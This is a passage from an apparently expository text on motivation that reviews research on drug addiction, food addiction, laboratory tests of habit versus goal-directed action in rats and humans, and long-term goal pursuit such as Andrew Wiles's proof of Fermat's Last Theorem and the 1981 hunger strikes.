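The Efe's ancestors did not evolve to want tobacco, which comes from the Americas and reached the forest only recently. The usual explanation for its appeal is that the drug acts on brain mechanisms that evolved earlier. In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, Nesse and Berridge (1997) argue that drugs that produce good feelings falsely signal a gain in fitness. Such feelings used to come from food, sex and social success, which the brain responded to only after processing information from the senses. Drugs produce the feelings without that processing. Cocaine, for example, stops neurons from reabsorbing the neurotransmitter dopamine after they release it, so dopamine accumulates whether or not anything good has happened.

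This error differs in kind from the jewel beetle's. The beetle's eyes and brain processed a misleading object in the usual way, whereas cocaine directly changes the result of that processing, and a smoker doesn't have to mistake a cigarette for something else.

*The Prehistory of Psychoactive Drug Use* (Hagen and Tushingham) describes the hijack hypothesis, the view that the brain's reward system evolved long before pipes, cigarette papers and syringes, and is vulnerable to chemicals that are unusually pure or concentrated or that people take in a new way.

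Some researchers object that the chemicals are not so new. Nicotine and cocaine are toxins that protect plants from being eaten, and the genes people use to break down such chemicals suggest that our ancestors were exposed to plant toxins throughout their evolution. The body reacts to nicotine as a poison, which is why a first cigarette often makes people feel sick. These researchers propose that the brain evolved to regulate how much of a toxin people take, because small amounts could have benefits such as killing parasites.

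There is some evidence for this among the Aka, another group of hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin. Casey Roulette and colleagues (2014) found that Aka men with more nicotine in their bodies had fewer intestinal worms, and that men given a drug against worms had lower nicotine levels two weeks later than men given a placebo. If the same holds for the Efe, smoking may have harmed their fitness less than it appears. But the men would not need to know anything about worms for smoking to protect them, so the finding is still about a drive to smoke, and gives no reason to think that smokers aim at health or descendants.

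### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate liking, the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", a motivational pull that reward cues trigger and that depends on dopamine. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull can differ from a conscious desire, and can even occur without one. People usually want what they enjoy, but Robinson and Berridge reject the idea that a drug becomes addictive by giving a great deal of pleasure.

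The distinction began with an experiment on rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a taste even if it doesn't choose to eat. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, and would presumably have starved without help. But they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, so they had lost the motivation to get sugar but still enjoyed its taste.

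Robinson and Berridge propose that in vulnerable people, repeated use of a drug, especially in binges, makes this dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues. "Wanting" then grows while liking stays the same or declines. The change can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. As the theory predicts, a study that followed drinkers for ten years found that those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

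The strongest human evidence that dopamine causes the wanting comes from Parkinson's disease. Patients who have not taken medication are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge eat.

A person can also work for a drug without noticing that it has any effect. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, studied five volunteers who had injected heroin in the past. To get one injection, a volunteer had to press a lever 3,000 times, with a light flashing after every 100 presses. The volunteers did not keep pressing for a placebo, but four of the five kept pressing for 3.75 mg of morphine, even though their reports of how it felt were no different from their reports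 on the placebo.

A planner who thought the injection was worthless would have had no reason to press, so the pressing looks more like a response that reward had strengthened directly. But there were only five volunteers, and the questionnaires could easily have missed a faint pleasant effect. In a similar experiment, cocaine users insisted that they were sampling two buttons equally and that both gave a placebo, when they were in fact choosing the one that gave a very low dose of cocaine.

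### Planning in the service of a drive

A bundle of heuristics could easily include a simple task like pressing a lever, but getting illegal drugs is usually more complicated. Robinson and Berridge point out that people who are addicted have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase, and that yesterday's method may not work today. They take this as evidence against the theory that addiction is just a habit.

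In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) tested that theory by making rats solve a new puzzle each day before they could take cocaine. The puzzles used a wheel, a lever and a hole for the rat's nose, and repeating the previous day's response was not enough. After four weeks, the rats still showed signs of addiction. They took more cocaine than before, worked harder for it, and kept taking it when it came with an electric shock.

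The result shows that rats can develop these signs without a fixed routine for seeking the drug. Habit may still play a part in human addiction, and the rats always took the cocaine in the same way, by pressing the same lever. A daily puzzle with three devices is also much easier than finding a dealer. The Efe are better evidence of planning. Someone who sets out for a village at dawn gets very little reward on the path for the first four hours, and has to know that the villagers have tobacco, that they will exchange it for work and that there is time to get home.

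The theory of "wanting" fits into the goal-pursuit calculation if cues can change the value of an outcome. One simple way to write this is

value of the drug now = k × usual value of the drug

where k rises with cues, stress and the state of the dopamine system. Suppose a woman who has given up smoking values staying off cigarettes at 10 and a cigarette at 4. She passes a colleague who is smoking, and k rises from 1 to 3. The cigarette is now worth 12. Even if a trip to the shop costs her 1, going is worth 11 and beats staying off, so she works out which shop is still open and goes there. An hour later k has returned to 1 and she regrets it. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can plan well throughout and still act against what she had decided. None of her beliefs about cigarettes has to change, and she need not enjoy this one more than usual. The same calculation would explain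 the surgeon's biscuits.

Flight attendants who smoke provide a real example of k changing. According to Robinson and Berridge, they typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. If craving depended only on the time since the last cigarette, it would build up steadily over the flight.

The Efe case therefore counts against both simple models. A bundle of stored responses can't easily account for the journey, and a planner whose values came only from considered judgement would probably not have made it so often when it did such harm to health and income. As with the midnight trip to the shop for chocolate, the Efe planned how to reach a goal that a drive had set.

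### Price, alternatives and payment for abstinence

A rival view is that drug use is a choice like other choices, and that talk of hijacked brains understates how much control users have. The psychologist Gene Heyman defends a version of this view in *Addiction* (2009). He points out that most people who were once addicted to drugs have stopped by middle age, often without treatment, and usually because of work, family, money or health.

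Drug users respond to prices. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries. Drug users also respond to alternatives, though less when the dose is high. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let opioid users work for morphine or for money. Raising the payment to $2 for each completed set of responses made them work less for the lowest dose of morphine they had been willing to work for, but not less for the highest dose.

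Treatment programmes use the same principle in contingency management, which gives patients vouchers, cash or prizes when a test shows that they have not used a drug. EMCDDA's *Contingency management to improve treatment outcomes in opioid users* summarises 74 randomised trials among people taking medication for opioid addiction. These rewards increased abstinence from stimulants by 0.70 of a standard deviation and from illicit opioids by 0.58, which are medium to large effects.

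The trials on smoking are larger and followed people for longer. Cochrane's *Can rewards help people quit smoking* (2025) found that 10 in 100 people who were offered rewards were not smoking at least six months after the start, compared with 7 in 100 who were not offered them. Among pregnant women the figures were 13 and 6. The effect continued after the payments ended, so people were not just abstaining until they had collected the money. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* (2026) cites a similar finding that drug treatment patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other kinds of care.

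Payment may also save lives. The University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* (2025) compared 1,481 American veterans who received contingency management for stimulant addiction with 1,481 similar veterans who did not. Within a year, 27 of the first group and 46 of the second had died. The patients were not randomly assigned, so those who enrolled may have been more determined to recover.

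These results rule out the idea that taking drugs is like a tic, since a voucher does not stop a tic. People must be weighing the drug against something else. Robinson and Berridge accept this, but say that addiction can be compulsive in a different sense, because excessive "wanting" distorts the choice itself. Someone may resist a craving many times, and more often when money is at stake, but a single failure can lead to a relapse. Robinson and Berridge also agree that many people who use drugs never develop such cravings and can stop when they choose.

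They still differ on whether a person's choices show what she values. The trials support the choice theorists less than they first appear to. Around 90 of every 100 smokers offered rewards had not quit at the last check, although most had presumably joined a trial because they hoped to. Larger rewards were also not clearly more effective than small ones. That is odd if smokers weigh cigarettes against cash, though Cochrane warns that comparisons between trials in different countries are crude.

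Some smokers stake their own money on quitting. In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% opened one. Like people who pay for software that blocks pornography, these smokers were planning against a desire they expected to have later.

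### Whether food can be addictive in the same sense

People in the feeding trials ate several hundred extra calories a day without reporting more pleasure, which might suggest that they wanted the food more than they liked it. But the researchers served the food, and eating more of a meal than one needs takes much less planning and effort than walking nine hours to get it.

Researchers usually measure food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, which Ashley Gearhardt, William Corbin and Kelly Brownell published in 2009. It applies the symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose drug addiction to eating, such as eating more than intended, failing to cut down, or carrying on despite harm. In the 2016 revision, a person meets the threshold if they have at least two of 11 symptoms and also have distress or difficulty in daily life. Gearhardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 14% of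 adults and 12% of children met the threshold in studies from 36 countries.

A questionnaire of this kind can find people who eat in a way that resembles addiction, but it can't show that the cause is the same. A dieter may well report cravings and failed attempts to cut down just because losing weight has made her hungrier. Hisham Ziauddeen, Sadaf Farooqi and Paul Fletcher (2012) argued that the evidence from brain scans was inconsistent, and that an addiction model might fit some people who binge but not obesity in general. Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues (2014) preferred the term "eating addiction" because nobody had identified a substance in food that acts as nicotine does in tobacco.

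Robinson and Berridge are also cautious, saying that some obese people who binge could conceivably have an eating addiction, since food cues produce unusually strong activity in their brain circuits for "wanting". They describe people born without the hormone leptin, who crave food constantly and whose brains respond strongly to food cues even after a meal. Intense wanting for food can therefore arise from a missing fullness signal, without any addictive ingredient.

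An experiment with rats suggests that the same brain circuits can serve either kind of addiction. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever a rat encountered a particular reward. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar went on to pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, while those that received it with cocaine did the reverse. Rats can evidently come to want sugar to an extreme degree, but the stimulation caused that here, so it remains open whether any food can produce such a want by itself.

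The dispute was still unsettled in 2025. Gearhardt and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that there was enough evidence to recognise addiction to ultra-processed food as a disorder, although neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, listed it. That year, Valerie Darcey, Hall and colleagues gave 50 healthy adults a milkshake high in fat and sugar and scanned their brains with a method used to measure the effects of addictive drugs. On average, they found no significant release of dopamine after the drink.

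That result counts against the claim that a milkshake affects the brain much as cocaine does. It is weaker evidence against the existence of food addiction, because the same kind of scan often fails to detect a clear dopamine release after opioids, which are addictive. The participants were also healthy volunteers, and most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted.

Another result from 2025 suggests some overlap between appetite for food and for drugs. Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder either low doses of semaglutide, which reduces appetite, or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving for alcohol and drank less on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. A shared mechanism would not mean that food is addictive, since drugs might act partly through circuits that evolved for food.

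In 2026 Gearhardt, Brownell and the historian Allan Brandt compared ultra-processed food with cigarettes, arguing that manufacturers had designed both to deliver a rewarding dose quickly and to encourage repeated use. The comparison describes the products reasonably well and may justify regulating them in similar ways. To show that the addiction is the same, researchers would need to follow people for years, as they did with the drinkers, and find that some come to want these foods more without liking them any better.

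## Laboratory tests of habit and goal-directed action

Someone who keeps smoking may want each cigarette or may be repeating a response to a cue, and it is hard to tell which in daily life. A test called outcome devaluation can distinguish the two in a laboratory, where researchers can teach a new action that earns a single reward. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test with rats in the early 1980s.

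### Rats, levers and spoiled food

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Researchers then devalue the pellets with no lever present, either by letting the rat eat until it wants no more or by letting it eat some pellets and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets.

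The test must withhold the pellets, because otherwise a rat could press out of habit, taste a pellet it now disliked, and press less as a result. When no pellets arrive, a rat can adjust only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that moderately trained rats press a lever less for devalued food than for food they still want, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. In Adams's 1982 experiments, devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in rats that had earned 500.

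A rat that has just eaten its fill might press a lever less only because it is no longer hungry. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a test that controls for this. Mice pressed a lever for a liquid food of one flavour, and the researchers tested each mouse twice, once after it had drunk that flavour freely and once after it had drunk another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they were working for than after drinking the other, so general fullness does not explain the difference.

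Proving that an animal has a habit is harder, because a rat that keeps pressing may just be confused. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, dealt with this by training 20 rats on two levers that earned the same sugar pellets. Two combinations of sound and light signalled which lever would deliver pellets. Half the rats then received lithium chloride after eating the pellets on three days, and the other half received harmless salt water.

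In the test without pellets, the two groups pressed about equally often, and both mostly chose the lever that matched the signal, so they evidently knew which lever to press. When the pellets returned, the rats that had been sick pressed less than the others and ate fewer of the pellets they earned, which confirms that they disliked the pellets.

In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine changed the last three training sessions so that one of the signals led to pellets only half the times it appeared. Rats that had been sick now pressed less than the others on that signal's lever, but not on the other lever. A single animal can therefore act out of habit after one signal and pursue an outcome after another a few minutes later.

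### Two learning rules

Researchers often describe habit and goal pursuit with two rules from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals or machines learn from reward. One rule stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of the action in a given situation, r is the reward that has just followed it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Q rises if the reward is larger than Q and falls if it is smaller. This is called model-free learning because it uses no model of what the action leads to. Q plays the same role as the response strength H in a heuristic bundle, with an added rule for how experience changes it.

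The other rule, model-based learning, is the goal-pursuit calculation. The animal makes this calculation anew at each choice, using P, the probability that the action leads to an outcome, and V, the outcome's current value.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the lever always delivers one, and the rat has trained for long enough that Q is also 1. The rat then eats pellets in its home cage and becomes ill, so V falls from 1 to 0. The computed value of pressing is now 1 × 0 = 0. But Q is still 1, because the rat has not pressed the lever since. Q falls only as the rat presses and gets nothing, by a fraction α each time. If α is 0.2, the values are:

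| Unrewarded presses so far | Stored value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 |

The stored value would fall in the same way in a rat that still liked the pellets, since neither rat receives any during the test. Researchers therefore compare the two rats, or two actions by the same rat, rather than treating persistence alone as a sign of habit. Devaluation should make no difference to pressing if stored values control it, but should make a difference from the first press if computed values do.

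Neither rule explains why long training should matter. With α at 0.2, a Q that starts at 0 reaches 0.89 after ten rewarded presses and 0.9999 after 40, so hundreds more presses barely change it. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain keeps both kinds of estimate and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so the brain should rely on it early in training. After long practice the stored value is reliable too, and using it avoids the errors that arise when an animal plans several steps ahead.

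### Does practice turn human actions into habits?

The first human versions of the test used snacks. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a study by Vivian Valentin and colleagues in which people were moderately trained on two actions that earned different foods, and then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. Afterwards, they chose the action for that food less often, as a goal pursuer would.

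Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) then tested whether more practice would change this. People lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&M's or corn chips, with a different abstract picture signalling each. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. All then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. The one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

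For years this was the only experiment to show that practice makes human actions insensitive to their outcome. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues made five attempts to produce the same effect:

| Task | People | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
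| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told people so. People then responded 74% less to the cue for that wrist and only 2% less to the cue for the other. The longer training made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, the comparison of 48 trials with 4 gave one hint of a habit, but it was probably due to chance, because people who had done 96 trials adjusted as well as those who had done 4.

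The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely and together had almost four times as many participants. People in both cities pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, whether they had trained for one day or three. In Amsterdam, the researchers added a faster test in which each picture appeared for 0.8 seconds and people were supposed to press only for the snack they still wanted. With 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

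Practice did change how the task felt. The people in Amsterdam who had trained for three days were more likely to say they had pressed without having to remember to. Evidently, an action can become automatic in this sense while the person can still stop it when the outcome changes.

De Wit and colleagues considered two reasons why their results might differ from Tricomi's. They had reminded people every day that they need not press for a snack they did not want, and they had tested people in quiet rooms, whereas Tricomi used a scanner, which is noisy and perhaps stressful. But Rani Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a scanner and also found no effect of training, as did Eva Pool and colleagues in a study at several sites. The simplest explanation is that Tricomi's result was a fluke, since that study had only 31 participants.

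A related test keeps the reward the same but changes whether the action produces it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had trained for three days reduced their key pressing just as much as people with less training.

### When the reward keeps its value

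Pool, Gera and their colleagues found that most individuals in both training groups hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. They suggested another explanation for their results, that the task may have produced habits so effectively that one day of training was enough and two more days made no difference.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these people were still pursuing the snack, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for when they were hungry again. Others might have pressed because they were bored or thought a high score would please the researchers. Smokers in an earlier study kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, presumably because they knew they would want more soon.

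To remove these motives, the researchers replaced the snacks with money. In Málaga, 107 students pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds of equal value. Fifty-five trained for one day, and the other 52 trained for three days and got six times as much practice. The researchers then sent a message announcing a crisis in which one of the two treasures would reduce the students' payment from then on.

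Again, the amount of training made no significant difference to how well people adjusted. This time most people, 71 of the 107, cut back sharply on the treasure that now cost them money. In the group with more practice 77% did so, compared with 56% in the group with less, which is the opposite of what a habit account predicts. Most of the remaining 36 also adjusted to some extent.

Before the test, the students had rated how pleasant they found each treasure. Those who adjusted least gave the costly one higher ratings, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments, where people who still liked the snack they had just eaten were more likely to keep pressing for it.

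The link is fairly weak and leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. The correlation was 0.32 in the new data, and 0.20 and 0.28 in the old. The Málaga experiment also had no group that ate snacks, and a written announcement may encourage people to think about what they are doing. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that a day of key-pressing produces a habit. It also shows how easily an observer can mistake goal-directed action for habit by assuming that a person no longer wants something.

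Some of the apparent habits came from the scoring method, which measured how far a person's pressing had fallen. People who had pressed very little in training could therefore show only a small drop. A few of the students classed as insensitive never pressed for the costly treasure during the test.

### Old responses under time pressure

People in these experiments could take their time. If a habit prepares a response quickly and planning then cancels it, a test that allows time for planning will miss the habit. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes how Robert Hardwick and colleagues looked for such habits. One group practised pressing four keys in response to four images about 4,000 times over four days. Another practised only until they knew the pairs, which took about 40 trials on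 average. The researchers then swapped the correct keys between two of the images.

When people had very little time to respond, those who had practised longer pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. So practice had made the old response faster to prepare, but people could replace it with the right one in just over half a second. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) found that people under time pressure were slower to switch away from a response they had practised heavily.

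These results show a habit of movement. Nobody had made the outcome worthless, so people still wanted to press the correct key. They knew which key that was, but their movements briefly lagged behind that knowledge.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with devaluation after identical training. Over six days, people made 1,440 choices for a character called Sam, who contacted four organisations by telephone or bicycle to meet people or see nature. On the seventh day, 29 people learned that Sam was bored with one of these outcomes, so they should not respond to the organisations that led to it. Another 28 learned that two of the organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them.

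Participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. When they had the least time, they made the old response more often if they had to replace it with another than if they had to withhold it because the outcome was worthless. Habit may affect the choice between movements more than the decision whether to move. But all participants had the same amount of training, so the comparison does not show how much of either kind of error came from practice.

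Another approach is to test responses that people learned long before the experiment. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, showed students pictures of traffic lights and asked them to press a key for one colour and do nothing for the other. With red and green lights, students pressed the key by mistake more often when green meant stop than when red did. With blue and purple lights, it made no difference which colour meant stop. Each group had only 25 students, and in a repeat of the experiment the difference in effect between the two pairs of colours narrowly missed statistical significance.

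In the first experiment, students did about as well when green meant stop as when blue or purple did. The old association seems to have helped them stop at red more than it hindered them from learning the new rule. In later experiments, telling students their score so far did not remove the difference between red and green, but also offering them money for accuracy did. People can therefore override even a response they have practised since childhood when they have an incentive to be accurate.

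### Ten days of digging for gold

The best evidence that practice can make people less sensitive to an outcome comes from a game people played on their own phones. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave 133 people an app in which they sent a spaceship to dig for gold they could exchange for money. They could open the app whenever they liked, and half of them opened it more than about 50 times a day. Each visit took around ten seconds and cost one unit of gold, and about one visit in three paid 15 units.

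Forty-five people on the third day, and 88 on the tenth, received a message that the warehouse was full until the next morning. Any further visit that day would cost gold and earn nothing. The researchers compared the number of visits after this message with the number on the day before, when a similar message had said the warehouse was only half full.

Visits fell by about 88% in the group with short training and by about 77% and 72% in two groups with long training, according to the study's statistical model. The difference was statistically significant, so a week of extra practice apparently produced some habit. But even after ten days of practice, people made roughly three-quarters fewer visits as soon as they learned that the gold was worthless.

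There are also reasons to be cautious about the difference between short and long training. The average scores for how far each person had adjusted were almost identical, at 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. People with long training were also no less likely than those with short training to stop visiting altogether. The researchers excluded ten people for opening the app too rarely, all from the long-training groups, so the players who remained in those groups may have been slightly keener. The people who used the app most also adjusted best to the full warehouse, although they had the most practice.

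If the effect is real, the design may explain why it appeared here and not in the snack experiments. People learned one short sequence of taps for one reward, as Adams's rats had learned to press one lever. The people practised over many days, in the places where they normally used their phones, and could stop to do something else. These conditions are much closer to how people pick up habits outside a laboratory.

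### The two-step task

Devaluation shows what a person does after learning, whereas the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, aims to show which rule they use while learning. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which a player chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads 70% of the time to box 1 and 30% of the time to box 2, and picture B does the reverse. Each box sometimes contains a coin, and the chance of finding one changes slowly during the game.

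The informative moments come after a rare result. Suppose a player starts by valuing everything at 0.5, chooses A, lands unexpectedly in box 2 and finds a coin worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the model-free rule raises the stored value of A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5, so the player should choose A again. A model-based player raises the value of box 2 to 0.6 and then works out

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

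B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and should switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the box that paid. By seeing how often people switch after results like this, researchers can estimate how much each person relies on each rule. Most studies find a mixture of the two.

Gillan and colleagues had 90 people play two such games online, one for gold coins and one for silver, at a cost of one cent per choice. After 200 rounds, the container for one colour filled up, so further coins of that colour were worth nothing. People then had 20 more turns, ten in each game, without seeing the results. Many completely stopped playing the game for worthless coins, but another large group played both games equally often.

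People who had relied more on model-based learning were better at stopping. Those who adjusted least showed no sign of model-based learning. A second experiment gave the same result with 95 people who had to choose between an action that earned worthless coins and one that earned coins that still counted.

Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation here than in the snack experiments. Just after the container filled up, people had four seconds to grab coins from a mixed display, and they took an average of 5.4 that still counted and 0.6 that did not. In the first experiment, how well people did this was unrelated to whether they stopped playing the worthless game. Some people therefore seem to have known the coins were useless but kept paying for chances to win them.

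The results could mean that planning prevents habits from forming, as the paper's title suggests, but they could equally mean that everyone forms habits and people who plan are better at overriding them. If habits came from model-free learning, people who did more of it should have been worse at stopping, but in both experiments the strength of model-free learning did not predict how well people stopped. De Wit and colleagues similarly suggest that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder may do poorly on devaluation tests because their planning is weak, not because their habits are strong. The same doubt applies to studies that use these tests to explain compulsive drug use.

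Even the link with planning did not appear in the phone experiment, where most participants also did a two-step task. Model-based learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted to the full warehouse, and people who did more model-free learning adjusted better. Gera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that keen players may simply have done more model-free learning and also adjusted better. For now, it is unsafe to assume that the stored-value rule describes human habit, however well the two seem to match in theory.

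### Habits learned over years

Healthy adults in these experiments had often repeated an action thousands of times, but they usually changed what they did as soon as they learned that its outcome had lost its value. A bundle of heuristics that did not represent outcomes could not do this. Someone who has pressed a pedal 33 times to avoid a shock, and stops when a researcher disconnects the electrodes, has had no chance to learn from experience that doing nothing is now safe.

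But three days is a short time to form a habit. Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked volunteers to repeat a new daily behaviour, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, and to record how automatic it felt. This feeling typically took 66 days to level off, with estimates for individuals ranging from 18 to 254 days. Most people in laboratory studies also know they are in an experiment and watch for changes in the rules.

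David Neal and colleagues (2011) came closer to a devaluation test of an old habit by giving people in a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less of it when it was stale. Those who usually had some ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less when the popcorn was stale. Habitual eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn when they used their non-dominant hand.

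This fits a habit triggered by a place and a familiar movement, and it is better evidence for such a habit than any of the experiments with keys. However, the researchers could not assign people to years of eating popcorn, so the regular eaters may have differed in other ways. Eating stale popcorn during a film also has little downside, and someone watching the screen has no particular reason to stop.

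The experiments provide limited evidence about the trainee surgeon's trip to the machine, because she still likes biscuits and nothing has devalued that outcome. If the biscuits had made her ill, she would probably have walked past. An observer who assumes she no longer wants them will mistake her desire for a habit, as with the people who pressed for snacks after a large helping. The experiments also do not test drives directly, since people do not crave outcomes such as pictures of gold bars.

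Habit explains other parts of her day much better. On her first morning at a new hospital, she may get halfway to the old one before she notices and turns round, even though she has no wish to go there.

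## Years of deliberate work towards a new goal

Habit can explain why the trainee surgeon gets halfway to the wrong hospital, but not why she has spent eight years learning to operate. In most of the laboratory experiments on habit, people earned each reward within seconds and practised for ten days at most. A long project may bring no reward for years and may include steps that nobody has taken before. The Efe's walks to get tobacco took planning too, but each lasted a day and served a craving.

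### Andrew Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. There are plenty when n is 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Fermat added that he had a proof, but he left no trace of one, and for more than 300 years nobody else found one either.

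Andrew Wiles came across the problem in a library book in Cambridge, England, when he was ten. In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, an interview, he recalls knowing at once that he had to solve it. He was 41 when he finally did, after several changes of method:

| Period | What Wiles worked on | Why he moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Early teens | Methods Fermat might have used | He got nowhere |
| University | Methods from the 18th and 19th centuries | He got nowhere |
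| Research career until 1986 | Other problems | A discovery linked Fermat to modern mathematics |
| 1986–1993 | The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture | He believed he had a proof |
| 1993–1994 | A gap in the proof | He closed it |

In 1986, the American mathematician Ken Ribet linked Fermat's equation to elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. He proved that any solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that broke the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a claim about all such curves that was then unproved. So if the conjecture was true, Fermat's equation had no solution. After a friend told him about this, Wiles decided to prove the conjecture.

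In the goal-pursuit model, Wiles valued a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as much as before, but P had changed, because work on elliptic curves now had some chance of leading to one. A single remark therefore redirected his work for the next eight years. A stored response would have grown stronger only after the new work had begun to bring rewards. However, the news changed more than P, because the conjecture was respectable mathematics and Wiles could expect to publish useful results even if he never proved the theorem.

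Wiles told almost nobody what he was working on, because he thought too many spectators would ruin his concentration. He did tell his wife, on their honeymoon. He had already finished a large piece of other research, and he published it in small instalments so that colleagues would not wonder what he was doing. He also knew he might fail however hard he worked, because the methods he needed might not exist for another hundred years.

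On 23 June 1993, Wiles announced a proof at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge, to thunderous applause, according to Plus' *Andrew Wiles* (2016). Mathematicians who checked the manuscript then found a gap. In *Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Singh describes him as hiding away, humiliated and ashamed. Wiles worked on the gap for about a year and brought in his former student Richard Taylor to help. In September 1994, he saw that an approach he had dropped years earlier would work if combined with the one that had failed. In a note for the Shaw Prize (2005), he recalls how hard it was to stop thinking about the problem and credits his daughters with distracting him just enough.

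Wiles kept the same goal for 31 years and replaced his methods whenever they stopped working, as we would expect if he was pursuing a goal. But the evidence that his goal stayed fixed is mostly his own memory, and he spent about ten years on other problems. He says that Fermat was always there, but a wish that doesn't affect what someone does is hard to distinguish from having no wish. His reaction to the news in 1986 is better evidence, because he dropped his other research to work on the conjecture and very few of the other number theorists who heard the news did the same.

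### Hunger strikes

Unlike a mathematician, who has to persist through discouragement, a hunger striker has to keep pursuing a goal against one of the strongest drives. In 1981, republican prisoners at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland refused food to win treatment as political prisoners, including the right to wear their own clothes. They joined the strike in stages to prolong the pressure on the British government. Ten died after 46 to 73 days without food.

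An earlier strike shows more clearly that the prisoners were pursuing an outcome. Seven men began refusing food in October 1980 and stopped after 53 days, when one of them was close to death and they believed the government was about to meet their demands. It did not, and Bobby Sands began the new strike the following March. Whether the prisoners fasted depended on whether fasting still seemed necessary to win their demands.

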